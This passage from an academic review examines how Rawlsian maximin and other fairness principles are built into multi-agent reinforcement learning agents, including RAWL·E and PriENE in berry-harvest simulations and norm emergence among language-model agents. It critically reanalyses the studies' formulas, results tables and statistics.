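Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and was never meant to tell a doctor how to treat patients. Harsanyi rejected this defence because a health service must decide whether to prioritise the sickest patients or those who would benefit most, and that choice may affect hundreds of thousands of people. He also asked what number of people could mark the point where one set of moral principles replaces another.

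G. A. Cohen also rejected the boundary but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), he argued that principles of justice apply to whatever affects the distribution of benefits and burdens, including people's personal choices. Suppose a surgeon will work longer hours only for much higher pay, and the extra operations benefit the poorest. Rawls's principle allows the higher pay because the poorest gain. Cohen would answer that the surgeon could do the same work for ordinary pay, so the inequality is necessary only because the surgeon insists on it. In his view, people who really accepted the principle would follow it in their own choices, including when they bargain over pay.

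Defenders of Rawls reply that the difference principle requires mutual benefit, so it does not ask the surgeon to work longer for no gain. They also point out that it compares the long-term prospects of social positions under different institutions, and one person's single choice can hardly affect those prospects. Just institutions then leave people free to pursue their own aims. Rondel, in *G.A. Cohen and the Logic of Egalitarian Congruence*, describes another reason for separating principles for institutions from principles of personal morality. Rawls held that principles of personal morality depend on the particular nature of persons, who can suffer from depression or weakness of will, and that institutions have no such nature. Cohen found this separation morally incoherent.

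RAWL·E agents apply maximin to their own actions, as Cohen would have people do. Human frailty is little reason to exempt them, since a program does not suffer from weakness of will, though the person it acts for might resent what it gives away. The point about long-term prospects is more serious, because RAWL·E agents compare the well-being of four particular individuals from one moment to the next. An agent on a rich plot might gather far more berries if it could keep some of the extra, and this might leave more for the poorest agent in the end. The society could allow this on Rawls's view, but a RAWL·E agent loses reward each time it keeps a berry that would have helped the worst-off.

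A better Rawlsian defence is available, though Woodgate and colleagues do not make it. One designer writes the reward for every agent, which is closer to framing an institution than to making a personal choice. Rawls's question would then be whether this reward leaves the worst-off position better in the long run than other rewards would. Researchers in multi-agent learning often write a Rawlsian objective in this form. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), for example, the agents maximise

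$$J_{\text{Rawls}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\min_i V_i(s_0)\big],$$

where $V_i(s_0)$ is the total reward that agent $i$ can expect over time from the starting state $s_0$. RAWL·E uses small rewards and penalties at each step instead, and only experiments can show whether these add up to a better long-run minimum.

### The three modules

In the experiments, four agents gather berries on a grid. At each step, an agent moves one cell, eats a berry or throws one to another agent. It can also pick up a berry where it stands. Its well-being is the number of steps, or "days", that it could survive on its health and the berries in its bag:

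$$v = \frac{\text{health} + 0.1 \times \text{berries}}{0.01}.$$

Health falls by 0.01 per day and a berry restores 0.1, so each berry sustains an agent for ten days. An agent with a health of 0.7 and two berries has 90 days left. Eating one of the berries does not change this number, because the formula already includes the berries in the agent's bag.

The ethics module compares the lowest well-being in the society before and after the agent acts, and from the comparison generates a self-directed sanction:

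$$F_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \xi & \text{if } v_{\min,t+1} > v_{\min,t},\\ 0 & \text{if } v_{\min,t+1} = v_{\min,t},\\ -\xi & \text{if } v_{\min,t+1} < v_{\min,t}. \end{cases}$$

Woodgate and colleagues set $\xi$ at 0.4. They compare the positive sanction to happiness from helping others and the negative one to guilt.

The interaction module adds the sanction to the environment's reward and learns from the resulting shaped reward $r'$ by Q-learning, using a neural network (a deep Q-network) instead of a table of estimates. The agent observes its own health and berries, the distance to the nearest berry, and the well-being of every agent. It stores its experiences and trains on random batches of 64 so that recent steps do not dominate its learning. A second copy of the network estimates future reward for each correction. The program updates this copy only every 50 steps, because learning can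 become unstable if these estimates change with every correction.

The norms module records what the agent does as if-then rules, such as "if health is high, berries are medium and a neighbour's well-being is low, then throw". Each rule has a fitness

$$\tau = \text{num} \cdot r' \cdot \lambda^{\eta},$$

where num is the number of times the agent has used it, $\eta$ is its age and $\lambda$ is a rate of decay. Every ten steps, the module deletes the least fit rules if it holds too many. A rule becomes a norm of the society when 90% of agents have it. Three agents out of four are only 75%, so a norm here needs all four.

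### One step with numbers

Suppose agents A, B, C and D have 90, 60, 50 and 20 days left. A has two berries and is deciding whether to eat one or throw it to D. If A throws it, A drops to 80 days and D rises to 30, so the minimum increases from 20 to 30 and A receives a sanction of +0.4. If A eats it, the minimum stays at 20, leaving aside the day every agent loses at each step.

The baseline in the experiments is a society of ordinary deep Q-learners, which receive a reward of 1.0 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one. For RAWL·E agents, Woodgate and colleagues reduced the reward for eating to 0.8 so that sanctions would not give these agents more reward overall.

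| A's immediate reward | Eat | Throw to D |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| RAWL·E, before the sanction | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| RAWL·E, sanction by the formula | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| RAWL·E, sanction by the experimental rule | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The baseline agent does better by eating, and the RAWL·E agent does better by throwing. If A throws, its network learns from a reward of 0.9, and its norms module raises the count for the rule that led to the throw, say from 9 to 10. With a decay rate of 0.9 and an age of 5, the rule's fitness becomes $10 \times 0.9 \times 0.9^5$, or about 5.3.

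The last row of the table comes from a different rule, which Woodgate and colleagues give in their description of the experiments. It gives an agent −0.4 if the agent could have improved the minimum but chose another action. Agent A could have thrown the berry, so it loses 0.4 by eating, and throwing now scores 0.5 more than eating instead of 0.1 more. The formula penalises an agent for making the worst-off worse off, while the experimental rule penalises it for failing to help them, much like Collins's implicit responsibility.

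The formula and the experimental rule also differ over agents that cannot help. If the ethics module measures well-being before and after the daily loss of health, D falls from 20 days to 19 whenever nobody helps. The formula then gives B −0.4 even if B has no berries to throw, whereas the experimental rule gives B 0. To apply the experimental rule, a program has to work out what each available action would have done, but the published algorithm for the ethics module receives only the two lists of well-being. It therefore cannot have produced that rule's sanctions without an additional step.

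### How closely the sanction follows maximin

Both rules depend on the direction of a change but not its size. Raising the minimum by one day earns the same 0.4 as raising it by fifty. Under the formula, an agent could lower the minimum by ten days in one step, restore it one day at a time, and gain $10 \times 0.4 - 0.4 = 3.6$ in sanctions, although the worst-off agent would be no better off.

Ties cause another problem. If C and D both have 20 days, throwing a berry to D leaves the minimum at 20, so A gets no positive sanction for helping one of the two neediest agents. Harsanyi notes that Rawls favoured breaking ties by comparing the next-worst-off, which would count helping D as an improvement. RAWL·E omits this refinement, so it also ignores harm to anyone above the minimum. A could reduce B's days from 60 to 30 without affecting the sanction.

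The sanction also does not give the worst-off the absolute priority that troubled Harsanyi. Eating still earns 0.4 after the penalty in the last row of the table, which is more than an agent gets for moving. If throwing were impossible for some other reason, an agent would accept a penalty of 0.4 to get a reward of 0.8. An agent's own reward can therefore outweigh the interests of the worst-off, whereas Harsanyi wanted larger benefits to other people to be able to outweigh a small benefit to the worst-off. Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that shaped rewards put different objectives on one numerical scale and so permit implicit trade-offs. They suggest combining shaped rewards with explicit prevention of unethical outcomes.

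### The berry-harvest tests

The agents played two versions of the game. In the "capabilities" harvest, short agents see only berries on the ground and tall agents only berries in trees. In the "allotment" harvest, each agent can gather only on its own plot of a community garden, and some plots yield more than others. In both versions, agents can throw berries to those who cannot reach enough. Each society ran for 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps, and an episode ended early only if all the agents died.

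| Average | Allotment, baseline | Allotment, RAWL·E | Capabilities, baseline | Capabilities, RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gini index of berries eaten | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Minimum well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | 5.81 | 7.69 |
| Fewest berries eaten by an agent | 3.79 | 4.50 | 3.62 | 3.98 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | 35.25 | 37.05 |
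| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | 16.52 | 16.96 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 | 38.07 | 40.50 |

On the allotments, the worst-off agent's well-being was 51% higher in the RAWL·E society, and total well-being was 16% higher. The Gini index of well-being was half as high. Throwing a berry only moves ten days of well-being from one agent to another, so sharing did not directly raise the total. The increase could have come from more gathering, since a new berry grows whenever an agent eats one.

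The number of berries eaten, whether by the worst-off agent or by the whole society, did not differ statistically significantly between the RAWL·E and baseline societies in either harvest. Woodgate and colleagues nevertheless cite higher berry consumption in their summary as the sign that social welfare improved. The gain in survival was significant, but they call its size negligible. They report a significant gain in total well-being only for the allotments. Their running text gives the baseline's total well-being there as 20.60, which is actually the RAWL·E society's total of berries eaten. The correct figure, 51.50, is in their table.

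The statistics also need to be read with care. The graphs average all 2,000 episodes at each step, and the standard deviations suggest that the significance tests used these averages too. Total berries eaten on the baseline allotments has a mean of 18.94 and a standard deviation of 11.35. A running total that rose steadily from 0 to 38 during an episode would have a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 11. If the tests did use these averages, most of the spread came from the passage of time, and the test could easily have missed a real difference in how much the societies ate.

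For minimum well-being, averaging would have had the opposite effect. The standard deviation in the baseline allotments is only 0.23, which is small for a game in which whole societies sometimes die out. Woodgate and colleagues report that the RAWL·E society did better by 3.09 standard deviations, a very large effect by the usual conventions. But if averaging had already removed the variation between episodes, that difference does not show that nearly every RAWL·E episode was better for the worst-off than nearly every baseline episode.

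The published settings also do not fit the results. Under those settings, agents start with a health of 5.0, or 500 days, so they could not die within 50 steps. Yet some societies died out, and the worst-off agent in the allotments had about 7 to 11 days left on average. Either the experiments used other values or the well-being figures are on another scale. This does not affect the comparison between the two societies if both ran under the same settings, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the public code.

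### What the comparison leaves out

RAWL·E is compared with only one baseline, and their rewards differ in more than the sanction. The reward for eating is 0.8 in RAWL·E and 1.0 in the baseline, which raises the value of a throw relative to eating from a half to five eighths, even without the ethics module. RAWL·E also lowers the reward for finding a berry from 1.0 to 0.8 and halves the penalties for failed attempts to eat or throw. Testing a society with RAWL·E's rewards but no sanction would have isolated the effect of the ethics module.

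Even that comparison would not show that maximin in particular made the difference, because an agent that earned a flat 0.9 for every throw might have shared as much. Agents that earned a bonus for lowering the Gini index, or for raising total well-being, would have been still more informative, because Woodgate and colleagues argue for one ethical principle over others. The harvest is also a poor setting for choosing between principles. A berry adds ten days to whoever gets it, so giving one to the worst-off never deprives another agent of more than the recipient gains. The tests include no case like Harsanyi's examples, in which maximin and utilitarianism disagree because the worst-off gain little from a resource that would greatly benefit someone else.

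As with Elessar, the researchers judged the agents largely by the quantity the agents had learned to improve. The sanction depends on minimum well-being, so a higher minimum mainly shows that the learning worked. This is still worth showing, because the sanction is based on single steps and the result covers whole episodes. The Gini index of berries eaten, which fell by more than half in both harvests, is more independent evidence because the sanction does not depend on it directly. Woodgate and colleagues also report that the results held across the other settings they tried, including societies of two agents.

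Much larger societies would be a harder test. With four agents, there is a good chance that an agent can help the worst-off one. In a society of a thousand, one agent's actions would rarely change the minimum, so the sanction it received would usually depend on what other agents did rather than on its own conduct.

The agents also know everyone's well-being exactly. Outside a simulation, they would have to rely on estimates or other agents' reports, and an agent that understated its health could receive berries that a needier one should have had. Woodgate describes the harvest scenarios as abstracted and plans to apply the methods to more complex, real-world scenarios.

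### Norms that record behaviour

Woodgate and colleagues report that more cooperative norms, meaning norms with throwing as their consequent, emerged in the RAWL·E society than in the baseline. Agents used these norms an average of 41.94 times on the allotments, compared with 26.32 in the baseline, and 26.58 times in the capabilities harvest, compared with 14.61. The printed effect sizes are small, at about 0.25, but the printed means and standard deviations imply effects of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, so the table seems to understate the increase.

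The RAWL·E society's norms also had higher fitness, but this is less informative because fitness is calculated from the shaped reward. A throw that raises the minimum earns a RAWL·E agent 0.9 and a baseline agent 0.5, so the same rule, used equally often, would have higher fitness in the RAWL·E society.

Cooperative norms in the RAWL·E society were also more general. One that emerged in the capabilities harvest was "if health is high, then throw". Woodgate and colleagues regard this generality as an advantage because the norm covers more circumstances. But the norm leaves out whether anyone needs the berry, which a norm based on maximin ought to include.

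The study's hypotheses are that the norms emerging in the RAWL·E society lead to less inequality, a higher minimum and the other improvements. The published algorithms do not support this causal order. The interaction module picks an action from the network's estimates, receives a reward, adds the sanction and updates the network. It then passes the situation, action and reward to the norms module, which returns nothing. An agent's listed observations do not include the norms, and no agent rewards or punishes another for following or breaking them.

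The sanction changed how the agents behaved, their behaviour changed the outcomes, and the norms module described the behaviour afterwards. If the program works as published, deleting that module would leave every figure in the results table unchanged. In Agrawal and colleagues' phone simulation, by contrast, agents used their rules to choose actions and to judge one another's reasons. RAWL·E's norms are regularities that an observer finds in the conduct of four trained networks. Morris-Martin and colleagues doubted that a norm had emerged at all in such cases.

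The difference would matter if a newcomer without an ethics module joined the society. In a society where norms guide conduct, the newcomer could learn to share from the other agents' rules or disapproval. In RAWL·E's harvest, no agent would object if the newcomer kept all its berries, and it would have no more reason to throw one to another agent than a baseline agent would. Woodgate and colleagues did not test such a mixed society.

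## Other ethical principles in learning agents, and their combination

Maximin, which guides RAWL·E agents, ignores everyone above the minimum. Suppose agents A, B, C and D have 9, 5, 4 and 2 berries. Maximin ranks this distribution equal to 90, 50, 40 and 2, because the minimum is 2 in both. It also permits A to take three berries from B, because B would still have 2, the current minimum.

Other principles handle these cases better but give bad results in others. Utilitarianism favours the richer society, but it would let D starve if A gained more than D lost. A strict egalitarian would object to the theft, but would also prefer a society where everyone has one berry to the one with 90, 50, 40 and 2.

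### Which principles an agent can apply

Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 works and arranged the ethical principles they found in a tree. The tree has a deontological branch, for principles concerning rules, rights and duties, and a teleological branch, for principles that derive duties from ends worth achieving. They class egalitarianism as deontological, and utilitarianism and maximin as teleological. The preprint's tree has 25 nodes, and Woodgate counts 21 principles in the version published in 2024.

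The information each principle requires matters more to someone programming an agent. All of them need a definition of welfare, such as berries or satisfied preferences. With that definition, an agent can apply maximin, utilitarianism and simple egalitarianism using only a list of outcomes. Luck egalitarianism, which holds that nobody should end up worse off through bad luck, also requires knowing which outcomes were due to luck. Proportionalism, which ties shares to contributions, requires a record of who contributed what. Most of the learning agents described below use only lists of outcomes, so they cannot distinguish a gardener who has few berries because of a poor plot from one who made little effort to pick them.

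Woodgate and Ajmeri found difficulties with every principle and suggest weighing several against one another, an approach known as pluralism. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi also see risks in imposing any single type of morality from above, but think it may be better for agents to learn ethical behaviour from the bottom up.

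### Counting everyone's outcome

Several researchers have trained agents to be fair without giving them norms. Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a welfare function that counts everybody but gives the most weight to those who have least:

$$G_w(u) = \sum_k w_k\,u_k^{\uparrow}.$$

Here $u^{\uparrow}$ lists the outcomes from lowest to highest, and the weights $w_k$ decrease along the list. If only the lowest outcome has any weight, the function is maximin, and if all the weights are equal, it is utilitarian. In the experiments each weight was half the one before, starting from 1/2. With these weights, the society with 9, 5, 4 and 2 berries scores

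$$\tfrac{2}{2} + \tfrac{4}{4} + \tfrac{5}{8} + \tfrac{9}{16} \approx 3.19.$$

The society with 90, 50, 40 and 2 scores 22.88, so the two no longer tie. If A takes three berries from B, the score falls from 3.19 to 2.75. Both results follow from the strictly decreasing weights. These guarantee that the score rises whenever somebody gains and nobody loses, and whenever a better-off person gives a worse-off one less than the gap between them, but RAWL·E's sanction guarantees neither.

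Agents trained directly on this function did poorly because they received conflicting information about whether they or another agent had caused a bad result. Zimmer and colleagues therefore gave each agent two policies. The self-oriented policy serves only the agent's own users. The team-oriented policy serves the welfare function, and takes into account the self-oriented policy's recommendations and how the neighbours' users are faring. An agent mostly follows the self-oriented policy early in training, but the chance that it does so falls to zero by the halfway point.

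In one test, ten agents of different sizes collected resources, and each grew larger and faster as it collected more. Agents with two policies had higher total income and greater equality than agents with one. In another test, each of nine agents controlled the traffic lights at one junction. Lights that minimised only their own junction's delay did worse overall than a fixed schedule, while the fair lights had the lowest waiting times.

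However, the traffic lights were fair to junctions but not necessarily to drivers, because each agent's reward was the total wait at its junction. That total can be low even if the junction always holds back a quiet side road. The method could treat each approach road as a separate user, which would better address the complaint of the east-west driver who always has to yield.

### Equality at each step and over time

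Fairness also depends on the period over which agents compare their rewards. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave learning agents both halves of Fehr and Schmidt's utility, the aversion to being behind (envy) as well as the aversion to being ahead (guilt). In a long game, agents receive rewards at different times, so each agent compares running totals in which old rewards fade:

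$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t,$$

where $r_j^t$ is agent $j$'s reward at step $t$, and $\gamma\lambda$ is a number below 1. If it were 0.95, an apple eaten 20 steps ago would count for about a third of a fresh one.

Five agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to clean a polluted water supply. In Harvest, apples regrow faster near other apples and never regrow in a patch once agents have picked every apple there. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50. Ordinary learners failed to cooperate in either game.

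Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where two of five guilty agents regularly cleaned and the group's total reward rose. Envy worked best in Harvest. A single envious agent fined the others enough to preserve the apples, though the fines consumed a huge amount of reward. The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy, which supports their explanation that both work by penalising selfish behaviour long before the apples run out. They also found that guilty agents are easy to exploit, so guilt works only if nearly everyone in the group feels it.

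Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Egoism, utilitarianism and egalitarianism in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, balance the three principles in their title and do not test them against one another. Egoism is an agent's own long-term reward, and utilitarianism is the average reward. Egalitarianism penalises squared departures from the average $\bar r^t$ at each step:

$$J_{\text{ega}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t -\gamma^t\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_i^t - \bar r^t\right)^2\right].$$

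Each agent trains an egoistic policy on local information, while a central "federation" trains a utilitarian and an egalitarian policy. Penalties keep the policies from drifting far apart. Dong and colleagues report that the method outperformed several others on both total reward and equality.

The egalitarian formula does not distinguish taking turns from one agent always going first. Suppose two cars meet at a junction at every step, and the one that goes first gets 1 while the other gets 0. The average is 0.5, and the penalty is 0.25 per step either way. The fading totals of Hughes and colleagues do differ between the two cases. With $\gamma\lambda$ at 0.95, the gap between the cars' totals settles at about 0.5 if they alternate and at 20 if one always yields.

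In a 2025 successor, *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, Dong, Li and colleagues made membership of the federation voluntary. Agents that stayed out earned less than members, which gives self-interested agents a reason to join. The gains over other methods were uneven. In three resource games, purely self-interested learners earned about as much in total as the voluntary federation. In one of these games, which had a single resource to share, some other methods produced more equal rewards.

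### Fairness as a constraint, and what a norm would add

Designers can also treat fairness as a limit that the agent must respect. Balakrishnan, Bi and Soh (2022), in *SCALES*, translate common principles into a problem of the form

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } J_C(\pi) < d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$, $J_C$ measures its unfairness and $d$ is the most unfairness the designer will accept. Maximin enters through the reward, as the lowest payoff among those affected, while many other principles become constraints. The framework has one decision-maker and several people affected by its decisions, so it is not multi-agent learning.

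In the main example, a government decides who gets subsidised health care, which costs more to provide for women. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that the policy with the highest reward subsidised almost all men and no women. They imposed five fairness constraints one at a time, and most produced a policy that denied the subsidy to both groups. They favour an exception that limits the gap in average benefit between men and women. It gave women the subsidy more often than men and reduced total reward by about 20%.

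The printed formulas do not fit the starting point. Under them, the subsidy never adds more to a person's benefit than it costs the government, so a policy that maximised reward would gain nothing by subsidising anyone. The example still shows that a designer who asks only for equal treatment may get a policy that treats everyone badly.

In a longer, ten-step version of the example, limiting the average gap between two people allowed the gap to exceed the limit at some steps, whereas limiting the gap at every step did not.

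These constraints resemble the acceptable region in Sileno and Zurek's account of norms, but they limit a policy's average unfairness without identifying which individual decisions are wrong, so a person refused the subsidy has no rule to appeal to. Under a norm such as "the government must subsidise anyone who is ill and unemployed", each person would know what to expect and who owes it to them.

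A norm would add something similar in Cleanup. The agents that feel guilt divide the work somehow, but a rota would set whose turn it is, and agents could then sanction whoever missed a turn. This might also protect them from a newcomer that feels no guilt. Envious agents in Harvest already punish others, but they do so because another agent is ahead, whether or not it has broken a rule.

### How PriENE combines principles

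Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, applied pluralism to the berry harvest. Their agents, called PriENE, learn by deep Q-learning from a shaped reward, as RAWL·E agents do, but they receive a self-directed sanction from each of three principles. With $u_i$ as the utility of agent $i$ and $\mu$ as the average, each agent compares three quantities before and after it acts:

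$$UT = \sum_i u_i, \qquad MA = \min_i u_i, \qquad EG = \sum_i |u_i - \mu|.$$

The utilitarian sanction is positive if $UT$ rises, the maximin sanction is positive if $MA$ rises, and the egalitarian sanction is positive if $EG$ falls. Changes in the opposite direction bring negative sanctions, and no change brings 0. The agent averages the sanctions and adds the result, $F$, to its reward from the environment:

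$$F = \frac{f_{UT} + f_{MA} + f_{EG}}{3}.$$

The environment's reward represents a fourth principle, egoism. The taxonomy had left egoism out, partly because agents concerned only with themselves would probably behave unethically.

The society with 9, 5, 4 and 2 berries again serves as an example, with berries as utility and each sanction having a size of 1. The total is 20, the minimum is 2, and the distances from the average of 5 add up to $4 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 8$. If A gathers two more berries, the total rises to 22, so the utilitarian sanction is +1. The minimum stays at 2, so the maximin sanction is 0. The average becomes 5.5 and the sum of the distances rises to $5.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 3.5 = 11$, so the egalitarian sanction is −1. The three sanctions average to 0.

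The table adds three other changes to the same starting position. Its last column gives the change in the welfare score from Zimmer and colleagues.

| Change | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian | Average | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gathers two berries | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +0.13 |
| A gives up three berries, but only one reaches D | −1 | +1 | +1 | +0.33 | +0.31 |
| A loses three berries | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −0.19 |
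| C gives D one berry | 0 | +1 | 0 | +0.33 | +0.25 |

When the other principles conflict and their sanctions cancel out, only the agent's own reward is left, so the agent follows egoism. The average is also neutral for the loss of three berries, although A is worse off and nobody is better off. The welfare score falls in that case because it includes the size of each gain and loss, whereas these sanctions, like RAWL·E's, do not.

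The egalitarian sanction also has a limitation, since it can be 0 when a gift reduces inequality. C and D both have less than the average, so a gift from C to D moves C away from the average and D equally far towards it. The sanction is therefore 0, although the Gini index falls from 0.275 to 0.25.

Woodgate and Ajmeri mention two alternatives to the average that may suit other situations. An agent could accept a negative sanction if any principle gives one. This would penalise the first three changes in the table, including the one that helps D but lowers the total. The agent could instead adopt the most common sanction, but the first and third changes each produce three different sanctions, so neither has a most common one. C's gift to D would receive a neutral sanction because two of the three principles are neutral.

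A designer can also rank objectives instead of averaging them. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez propose a way to design environments in which agents are guaranteed to learn to put a shared ethical objective before their individual ones. An agent's own reward could then no longer outweigh the ethical objective. But the designer would still have to choose that objective when utilitarianism and maximin disagree.

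### Five societies compared

Woodgate and Ajmeri tested PriENE in a harvest in which each agent can collect berries of only one colour, and some colours are more plentiful than others. Agents can throw berries to one another across the grid. The other societies were an egoistic one without sanctions and one for each of the three other principles. Each society ran for 1,000 episodes, and an episode ended after 200 steps or when every agent had died. The berry figures are averages of what agents had accumulated by the end of an episode.

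| Average | Egoistic | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian | PriENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Fewest berries | 2.06 | 1.96 | 2.09 | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Most berries | 35.48 | 42.90 | 37.95 | 29.28 | 35.00 |
| Total berries | 69.12 | 77.14 | 79.51 | 65.82 | 78.64 |
| Steps survived | 95.08 | 100.55 | 106.20 | 94.83 | 106.85 |

Woodgate and Ajmeri emphasise that PriENE has less inequality than the egalitarian society, a higher minimum than the maximin society and a higher total than the utilitarian society. These comparisons are correct, but the egalitarian society has the highest minimum and the maximin society has the highest total.

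No society trained on a single principle scored highest on the measure that principle aims to improve. Even the egoistic society's richest agent had fewer berries than the utilitarian society's richest agent. The maximin society's result is the most surprising, because its worst-off agent had only 0.03 more berries than the egoistic society's worst-off agent, while its total number of berries was 15% higher than the egoistic society's.

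One reason may be that agents learn from changes at each step, whereas the table measures whole episodes. Dividing total berries by steps survived gives about 0.77 per step for the utilitarian society and 0.75 for the maximin society. The utilitarian agents gathered fastest, as their sanction encouraged them to, but the maximin society collected more in total because it survived longer. The utilitarian sanction also gives no credit for throwing a berry to another agent when the total stays the same, which would help explain why the utilitarian society was the most unequal.

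The egalitarian sanction may have helped the worst-off more than the maximin sanction did because agents could earn it more often. In the example, A reduces the distances from the average by giving a berry to either C or D, but raises the minimum only by giving one to D. The egalitarian sanction also penalises a rich agent for gathering more, which fits that society's low total. The Gini index is relative to the average, so a society with more berries can have the same gaps and a lower index. This could explain why PriENE had slightly lower inequality.

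Deaths are another possible cause, because Woodgate and Ajmeri define the utilities over living agents only. If D falls to 0 berries and dies, the minimum among the living rises from 0 to 4, and the distances from the average shrink from 10 to 6. Unless the program handles deaths separately, the maximin and egalitarian sanctions would then both be positive, and the agents would earn a bonus because the worst-off one had died.

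Chance could also account for some of the ranking. Woodgate and Ajmeri call the results preliminary, and their two-page paper gives no significance tests or measures of spread. PriENE beat the egalitarian society by 0.01 on the Gini index and outlasted the maximin society by less than one step. Its lead over the maximin society in minimum experience is larger (2.81 against 2.09) and would be worth confirming.

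The comparison also does not isolate the effect of combining principles. When only one principle favours an action and the others are neutral, a PriENE agent receives a third of the sanction that an agent with only that principle would, assuming each principle's sanction is the same size before they are combined. The weaker sanctions alone might have changed the results. Testing single-principle agents with smaller sanctions, and PriENE agents with the other ways of combining principles, would show whether combining principles matters.

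If the figures hold up, PriENE is a reasonable compromise. Compared with the maximin society, it raises the minimum by about a third and lowers the total by 1%. Compared with the egalitarian society, it has a 19% higher total but a 13% lower minimum. People who disagree about the principles will also disagree about which of those last two societies is better. Woodgate notes that rational people can disagree about facts, preferences and what has moral value. PriENE's average addresses only disagreement about moral value, because all three sanctions start from the same figures for how each agent is doing.

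PriENE agents have no explicit norms, and all the agents in a society follow the same principles. Woodgate and Ajmeri plan to study the influence of norms and to mix agents that follow different principles.

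## Norms among agents built on language models, 2023 to 2026

Agents built on language models can state and dispute rules, whereas PriENE's agents share berries without any rule about sharing that they could state or dispute. A language model is a neural network that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. To turn it into an agent, researchers write a prompt that describes a character, its goals and what it has recently seen, and a program carries out the action that the model writes in reply. A norm among such agents can be a sentence such as "no smoking indoors", which one agent proposes, another disputes and a third uses to judge a smoker.

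Using language models also makes it harder to tell where a norm comes from. A Q-learner starts with no knowledge of norms, so its behavior depends on the rewards and the other agents it meets. A language model's training data already includes many texts about smoking bans, tipping and fair shares. If agents built on the model settle on a norm, the cause may be their interaction, the prompt or the training data.

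*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests for telling these apart. First, the agents' behaviour has to become more uniform. Second, the agents have to maintain that behaviour socially, so it should disappear if they lose the means to reward or punish one another, unless they have internalised it. Third, repeated runs under similar conditions should be able to end differently, just as different countries came to drive on different sides of the road. If every run ends the same way, something other than the group's history determined the outcome.

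### Norms that spread by conversation

Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, built CRSEC, an architecture in which each agent keeps a database of personal norms. Each entry contains the norm in plain words, its importance from 1 to 100, whether it is active, whether it is valid, and its type, which is injunctive (what people ought to do) or descriptive (what most people do). Only a few agents, called norm entrepreneurs, start with norms, which the model derives from their character descriptions.

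When an agent sees behaviour that conflicts with one of its norms, it can start a conversation about the conflict. The listener then uses its language model to look for a norm in what the other agent said. Agents can also infer norms by watching others. A candidate norm has to match the conversation or thought it came from, be new to the agent, be of the right type and not conflict with the agent's existing norms. If the norm passes these checks, the agent takes it into account when planning and acting. Agents with many norms periodically merge related ones into a more general norm.

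Ren and colleagues placed ten agents, three of them entrepreneurs, in a café in Smallville, a simulated town that other researchers had introduced in 2023. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some liked to smoke in public, talk loudly or leave tips, and others preferred the opposite. All three entrepreneurs opposed smoking indoors and favoured quiet, and two favoured tipping. Each run covered two simulated days, took about a week and cost more than $500.

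Norms of not smoking indoors, being quiet in public and tipping after meals emerged in all five runs. By the end of the second day, every agent had accepted and was following the first two. One agent, a habitual smoker called Carlos, put out his cigarette when another customer complained, but lit up again 12 minutes later. After an entrepreneur told him that the café prohibited smoking, he added the norm to his database, and the next day he reminded someone else of it.

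The experiment shows that a norm expressed in words can shape an agent's plans and actions, even against the agent's stated preference. It is weaker evidence about where norms come from, because no entrepreneur campaigned for smoking, the prompts told agents to consider their norms, and the comparison did not include a society without the architecture. All five runs also ended the same way, which by Anagnou and Salge's third test means that something had fixed the outcome, perhaps the entrepreneurs' majority or the model's familiarity with these norms. Including entrepreneurs who campaigned against tipping, or for an unfamiliar practice, would have helped to separate these two explanations.

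The check for conflicts also favours whichever norm an agent accepts first. An agent that has accepted "tip after meals" will reject "do not tip", however good the argument for it. Ren and colleagues conclude that descriptive norms are harder to establish than injunctive ones, but their only descriptive example, tipping, was also the only norm on which the entrepreneurs disagreed.

Thirty people each followed two days of one agent's activity and rated how well the model's outputs suited its inputs, giving an average of 5.63 out of 7. Inferring norms from observation was among the lowest-rated steps, at 5.13. The raters noticed that the model gave most norms an importance of 80 to 100, so an agent could hardly tell a serious norm from a trivial one. Ren and colleagues did not measure whether the norms were fair, and they acknowledge that harmful norms could emerge in the same way.

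### Conventions and a bias that only groups have

A simpler experiment, reported in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), tested whether language models can agree on a convention that nobody campaigns for. It used the naming game, in which two randomly paired agents each choose a name for the same thing, in this case from ten letters of the alphabet. If both agents chose the same letter, each gained 100 points. Otherwise, each lost 50. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and the prompt did not mention that the agent belonged to a population.

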